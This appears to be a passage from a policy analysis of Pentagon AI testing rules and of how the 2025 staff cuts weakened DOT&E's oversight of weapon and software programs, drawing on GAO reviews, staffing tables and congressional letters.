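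In January 2026, five months after the survey closed, the Secretary of Defense issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI first" force. According to GAO, the strategy set new timelines for AI development and required DOD to measure how new AI affects its missions. It also redefined part of Responsible AI to mean using models free from usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. CDAO must align existing AI policy with the strategy.

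In a January speech reported by NPR, the Secretary complained of staffing and committee cycles that last months or years, and said that the national security risks of moving too slowly outweigh the effects of "imperfect alignment". This is a serious argument when rivals are investing heavily in military AI, and GAO did not measure whether Responsible AI work delays projects.

But DOD's 2022 Pathway presents Responsible AI as a way to move faster, because troops adopt systems sooner if they trust them. GAO didn't measure that either. Its two recommendations wouldn't slow programs much in any case, since neither makes a program wait for an approval. Maven is a better test of the argument, because DOD started quickly by leaving out requirements and then had to add them later to hold vendors to account.

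### Where DOT&E comes in

None of the ten recommendations is for DOT&E:

| GAO review | Who must act | DOD's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI buying, June 2023 | CDAO, Army, Navy and Air Force (one each) | Concurred |
| AI workforce, December 2023 | CDAO (two), personnel and readiness under secretary (one) | Partially concurred |
| AI acquisitions, April 2026 | Acquisition and sustainment under secretary (one) | Concurred |
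| Responsible AI, October 2026 | CDAO (two) | Concurred |

GAO did not directly examine DOT&E's testing of AI in any of these four reviews, so they can't show whether DOT&E tests AI well. GAO also did not list DOT&E among the central DOD offices it consulted for the 2023 buying review.

GAO's findings matter to the office because its rules depend on work by CDAO and program managers. DOT&E's 2023 strategy plan called for new guidance on testing AI, and the office issued DOD Manual 5000.101 in December 2024. The manual covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition pathway.

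The manual sets out four kinds of data. Developers train a model on one set and tune it on another. They share a third with testers so that both measure the model in the same way. The fourth is an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no examples with the others. It must include inputs unlike the training data, to show how the model performs in unfamiliar conditions. This is a stricter version of the White House's advice on vendors.

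Program managers must also give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. They can do so only if the contract includes the necessary rights, which Maven's officials had trouble obtaining. Test strategies must include a plan to monitor the system and identify changes that call for more testing. Testers have to help detect data drift in time and support ways to return to an earlier version if the model performs poorly.

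The manual had been in force for about six months when GAO began its survey, yet three of ten respondents did not know whether anyone would monitor their system's outputs. This suggests that a requirement in a testing manual can take a long time to reach the people building a system. The respondents may not have broken the rules, since an early project may not have a test strategy yet.

Testers must also use the Responsible AI toolkit to judge whether a system is consistent with DOD's five ethical principles. Under the manual, CDAO issues guidance on testable requirements and test methods for AI, and works with DOT&E on common tools. Vacancies at CDAO could therefore cause problems for DOT&E.

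Two months after the manual, the office that oversees developmental testing published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). According to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a DOD information center, manuals set out what DOD requires and guidebooks explain how to do it.

The guidebook is more open about the limits of testing. It says comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, partly because a small change in input can alter the output and partly because some models are too complex to interpret. Developers also change their systems quickly. Testers therefore can't safely generalize from one test to how the system will behave elsewhere.

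The authors recommend involving testers from the start of development and having them help shape the requirements and the plan for how troops will use the system. They also recommend supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to check a system's properties. Another guidebook, from the Department of Defense (2025), covers autonomous systems.

Both documents call for early and repeated testing, but under the manual, operational testers also judge whether a system's users notice unexpected behavior and react in time. A program needs to test this as well, because a model that scores well in a laboratory can still be hard for a tired operator to supervise.

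Neither document properly covers generative AI. DOT&E's manual excludes it, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The guidebook leaves generative AI to future releases. DOD's general rules on operational testing and software still apply, but they don't cover how to judge a model that can answer the same question differently each time.

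DOD began buying AI before it had those procedures. In July 2025, according to GAO, it signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a $200 million ceiling, to speed up its use of advanced AI. DOT&E, which had lost much of its staff by then, is responsible for writing the missing operational test procedures.

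## Can DOT&E still oversee these programs after the 2025 staff cuts?

DOT&E can still oversee DOD's largest weapon programs, but less thoroughly than before May 2025, and it oversees fewer programs overall. In June 2026, GAO attributed both limits to the staff cuts. Oversight of software will probably decline more than oversight of hardware, because software has to be tested repeatedly.

### The order to shrink the office

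The Secretary of Defense ordered the cuts in a memorandum of May 27, 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found redundant, non-essential and non-statutory work in the office, and that this affected DOD's ability to get weapons to troops quickly. He did not name the work. His main orders were:

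- DOT&E must immediately drop any redundant or non-statutory work.
- It must shrink to 30 civilian posts, with no more than one senior executive, and 15 military personnel.
- Civilians without one of the 30 posts must receive layoff notices within seven days, and all the office's senior executives must go on leave at once.
- Contracting officers must end all contractor support within seven days. DOT&E may ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.

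The Secretary also appointed Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the Director's duties.

He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office lost 96 authorized civilian posts, which would save that much only if each post cost more than $3 million a year. Most of the saving would therefore have to come from contracts and the programs DOT&E manages. In August 2026 members of Congress were still asking who had calculated the $300 million figure and how.

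DOD had a reasonable argument for some cuts. It told MeriTalk (*DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*) that it wanted to remove "redundancy in the defense acquisition system", and the military departments do have their own test organizations. DOT&E also manages programs that a DOD directive assigned to it, such as one that helps planners choose munitions for a target. The Secretary said in a video, reported by DefenseScoop, that troops would get what they need faster. GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes.

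But the cuts also reached the action officers, who assess individual weapon programs. Their work supports the Director's statutory duties, so the cuts went well beyond optional functions.

### What GAO examined

A Senate committee asked for GAO's review in its report on the fiscal year 2026 defense bill. From January to June 2026, GAO compared staffing data from before and after the memorandum, read documents, and interviewed officials at DOT&E, the Deputy Secretary's office and DOD's human resources provider. It also read documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research center that supports DOT&E under contract.

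GAO made no formal recommendations, and DOD sent only technical comments. The department has therefore never had to accept or dispute the findings in writing, although it had to do so for GAO's 13 recommendations on test policy.

GAO's review covers DOT&E's capacity and does not retest any weapons. None of its three questions is about software or AI, and its letter, summary and staffing tables do not mention either. Most of the evidence on how the cuts affect software and AI testing comes from DOT&E's own annual report.

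### How many people and programs are left?

DOT&E had 126 authorized civilian posts before the order and 30 after it, according to GAO figures in Military Times (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the posts were filled, while Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilian staff.

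The office issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, before a government-wide pause in November. By January 2026 it had recovered to 45 authorized posts. GAO's table shows where they are:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
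| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May 2025 column adds up to 89, which is 37 short of 126, possibly because the table omits units that no longer exist. Military Times reports that the reorganization eliminated two directorates, one for net-centric, space and missile defense systems and one for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, but GAO's table does not confirm that this explains the gap. For the whole office, 126 is the better figure, while the table is useful for comparing the units that remain. Land warfare has lost about three-quarters of its posts, while the Cyber Assessment Program has nearly recovered.

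The oversight list shrank too. It included between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal year 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit watchdog, reports a different drop, from 251 to 152, perhaps because DOT&E issues the list at irregular times.

The drop of 92 overstates how many programs lost oversight they still needed. GAO found that some programs had finished testing or merged with others, and DOD had canceled some. DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its attention. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the three criteria the office used to review the list: a program's cost, interest from Congress or DOD leaders, and its importance in combat.

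In July 2025, DOT&E stopped overseeing the Navy's John Lewis-class refueling ships after it had finished testing and reporting on them, as one would expect. But that month it also stopped overseeing operational testing of the Over-the-Horizon Weapon System, a ship-launched anti-ship missile, although the Navy doesn't plan to finish that testing until fiscal year 2027. DOT&E will still assess the missile's lethality, but not whether the weapon is effective, suitable or able to survive a cyberattack.

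The shorter list has made up for only part of the staff loss. DOT&E had about two programs for each authorized civilian post before the cuts, and nearly four in January 2026. This ratio is crude because it counts administrative staff and leaves out military personnel and contractors.

In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle tier efforts, though Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to widen this oversight. Many of the efforts left off the list may be small, since the count of 110 is much broader than the 20 middle tier programs in GAO's 2025 assessment. The February figure also doesn't show how many efforts the office oversaw before the cuts.

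### How each loss weakens oversight

Action officers told GAO that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. With less time for each program, they can more easily miss a problem in a test plan or in the results. Working longer hours helps less with missing expertise. GAO's review identified a gap in electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar and radios. An officer who works on armored vehicles, for example, may not realize that a test used an outdated jammer.

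Ending the contractors' work also cut off action officers' access to DOD's raw test data, which IDA manages, for about two months. According to the August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Warren, which cites GAO's slides, this made it harder for the officers to cover for colleagues who had left. The officers have since regained access, but DOT&E still depends on a contractor's system for the evidence it needs to check a program.

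DOT&E also lost some of its secure workspace. Staff can't read classified test data at an ordinary desk, so even those with the right clearance may be unable to do the work.

The reorganization also removed the senior civilian deputies. According to Military Times, their rank was roughly equal to a two-star general's, which helped them in dealings with the military departments. They also provided continuity when Directors changed. Action officers at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary civil service scale, now act as deputies on top of their own jobs, without supervisory authority. The head of the office told GAO he was working to make these supervisory posts. That would help, but the deputies would still rank below their predecessors. Seniority matters when the office has to press a reluctant program for a contractor's data.

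### What GAO measured and what staff fear

GAO had records of the lost positions, the shorter oversight list and the small number of middle tier efforts on it. It relied on action officers' accounts for workloads and missing expertise. These officers know the work best, but they may emphasize the harm because they have just lost colleagues to the cuts.

The officers also warned that more weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO takes this risk seriously, but Military Times points out that GAO did not confirm a case. That is only slightly reassuring, because the cuts were about a year old when GAO finished and undocumented problems are hard for auditors to find.

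GAO reported that staff were also concerned that the military departments could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire testing, but it did not establish that any department had done so. A program that avoids a test also avoids its cost and the chance of a bad report. To show that this was the motive, GAO would need to know why programs chose the middle tier, and a program that chose it for speed, which is a legitimate reason, would look much the same from outside.

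### What the cuts mean for software and AI

DOT&E's absence from an August 2025 test is the clearest sign that the cuts have affected its oversight of software. DOD's joint interoperability testers carried out a cyber assessment of part of DoD365, the department's version of Microsoft's online office software. DOT&E said it could not observe the test "due to staffing shortages" and planned to read the testers' report instead. The test was the only operationally realistic one that year among the digital modernization projects that DOT&E monitors. Reading a report is a weaker check than observing the test, because an observer can see how the testers worked and what they left out.

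The Cyber Assessment Program has done better. Its teams attack DOD networks as an enemy would and help the owners fix the weaknesses they find. Its posts fell from ten to five and then rose to nine. It listed 72 events and campaigns for fiscal year 2025, including work on AI, and hosted three working groups on methods and tools for assessing AI. But the program mainly examines networks and how well military commands defend them. It cannot replace an action officer who follows an aircraft's software from one release to the next, and the air warfare unit has gone from 14 posts to 6.

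Testing AI also requires skills that DOT&E considers scarce. In its annual report, the office says testers need expertise in software integration and data analytics to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It plans to study what expertise DOD's test workforce lacks after recent reductions. DOT&E has not yet written test procedures for generative AI, and one of the directorates it lost handled policy and emerging technologies. Other staff may have taken over that work, but they have less time for it.

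DOT&E hopes technology will help. It plans to work with companies to build diagnostics into software so that faults show up early. One of its programs, which supplies testers with intelligence on enemy weapons, is developing an AI tool to summarize documents and find contradictions between them. Such tools could save action officers time, but a person still has to decide whether a test was realistic enough.

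The best evidence in the office's favor is its output. In fiscal year 2025 DOT&E approved 28 test strategies or master plans and 87 individual test plans, and published 43 reports. It also kept delivering bad news:

- It rated only four of 11 systems operationally effective, or 36%, compared with 53% over the previous nine years.
- It rated three of 13 systems operationally suitable, or 23%, compared with 48%.
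- It reported that the F-35 fighter's latest software for its newest hardware was unsuitable for dedicated operational testing.

These results give no sign that DOT&E has become easier on weapon programs. However, fiscal year 2025 began in October 2024, so almost eight months of it came before the cuts. The report for fiscal year 2026, due by January 31, 2027, will be a better test of what the smaller office can do.

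### How Congress has responded

In place of recommendations, GAO gave Congress three matters to consider:

- whether DOT&E needs an explicit requirement to oversee middle tier, classified and other programs outside the major defense acquisition category;
- whether the Director has enough authority over staffing and leadership posts to provide the oversight Congress expects;
- whether DOD needs its own store of digital test data, and DOT&E more secure workspace.

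The middle tier matters most here because the Secretary told DOT&E to drop work the law doesn't require. That gives the office a reason to leave these programs alone unless Congress requires it to oversee them. But DOT&E would need more staff to oversee more programs, or each would get even less attention.

Congress had already addressed DOT&E's funding in section 904 of the fiscal year 2026 defense act, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties. Lawmakers argue that GAO's findings show DOD is not meeting this requirement. They can cite the section as a legal standard, but it does not restore any posts by itself.

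An explanatory statement published with the 2026 appropriations act gave DOT&E 60 days to report on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not sent the report by May 2026. In June, GAO said DOT&E was analyzing its workforce and workload in response to a congressional inquiry, which means DOD is working out how many people the office needs only after cutting its staff.

### The missing annual reports

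On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which DOD issues to military personnel and to some officials and contractors. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Amy Henninger, the Director, ordered the removal.

A DOD official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is plausible because AI can quickly combine details scattered across thousands of pages. But removing the links does little to protect reports that anyone could have copied for years. POGO found on August 17 that people who knew the addresses could still open the files on DOD's website, and it has posted its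 own archive. DOT&E can also put sensitive findings in a classified version.

The removal may also be illegal. POGO cites a law requiring DOD to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website, and argues that wanting better security does not override that law.

Losing public access to future reports would matter more than losing access to the old ones. Congress would still receive the new reports, but outside experts, journalists and taxpayers would lose one of their main ways to check on both the weapons and the office. For example, DOT&E disclosed in its latest annual report that it had missed the DoD365 assessment because it lacked staff.

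Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Defense News' sister publication that it was "suspicious" for DOD to gut the office before proposing a huge spending increase. The timing alone doesn't prove a motive. Murphy named Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system, as a project that needs more scrutiny. It was still on DOT&E's oversight list in September 2025.

In their August 12 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democrats on the armed services committees, urged the Secretary to reverse the cuts and restore the reports. They asked how much the staff losses had contributed to the removals from the oversight list, and whether the military services or defense companies had helped choose which programs to remove. They also requested any analysis by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, which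 DOD had acknowledged was involved in the internal review.

The lawmakers set a deadline of August 26. Defense News did not mention a reply when it covered the letter on August 31.
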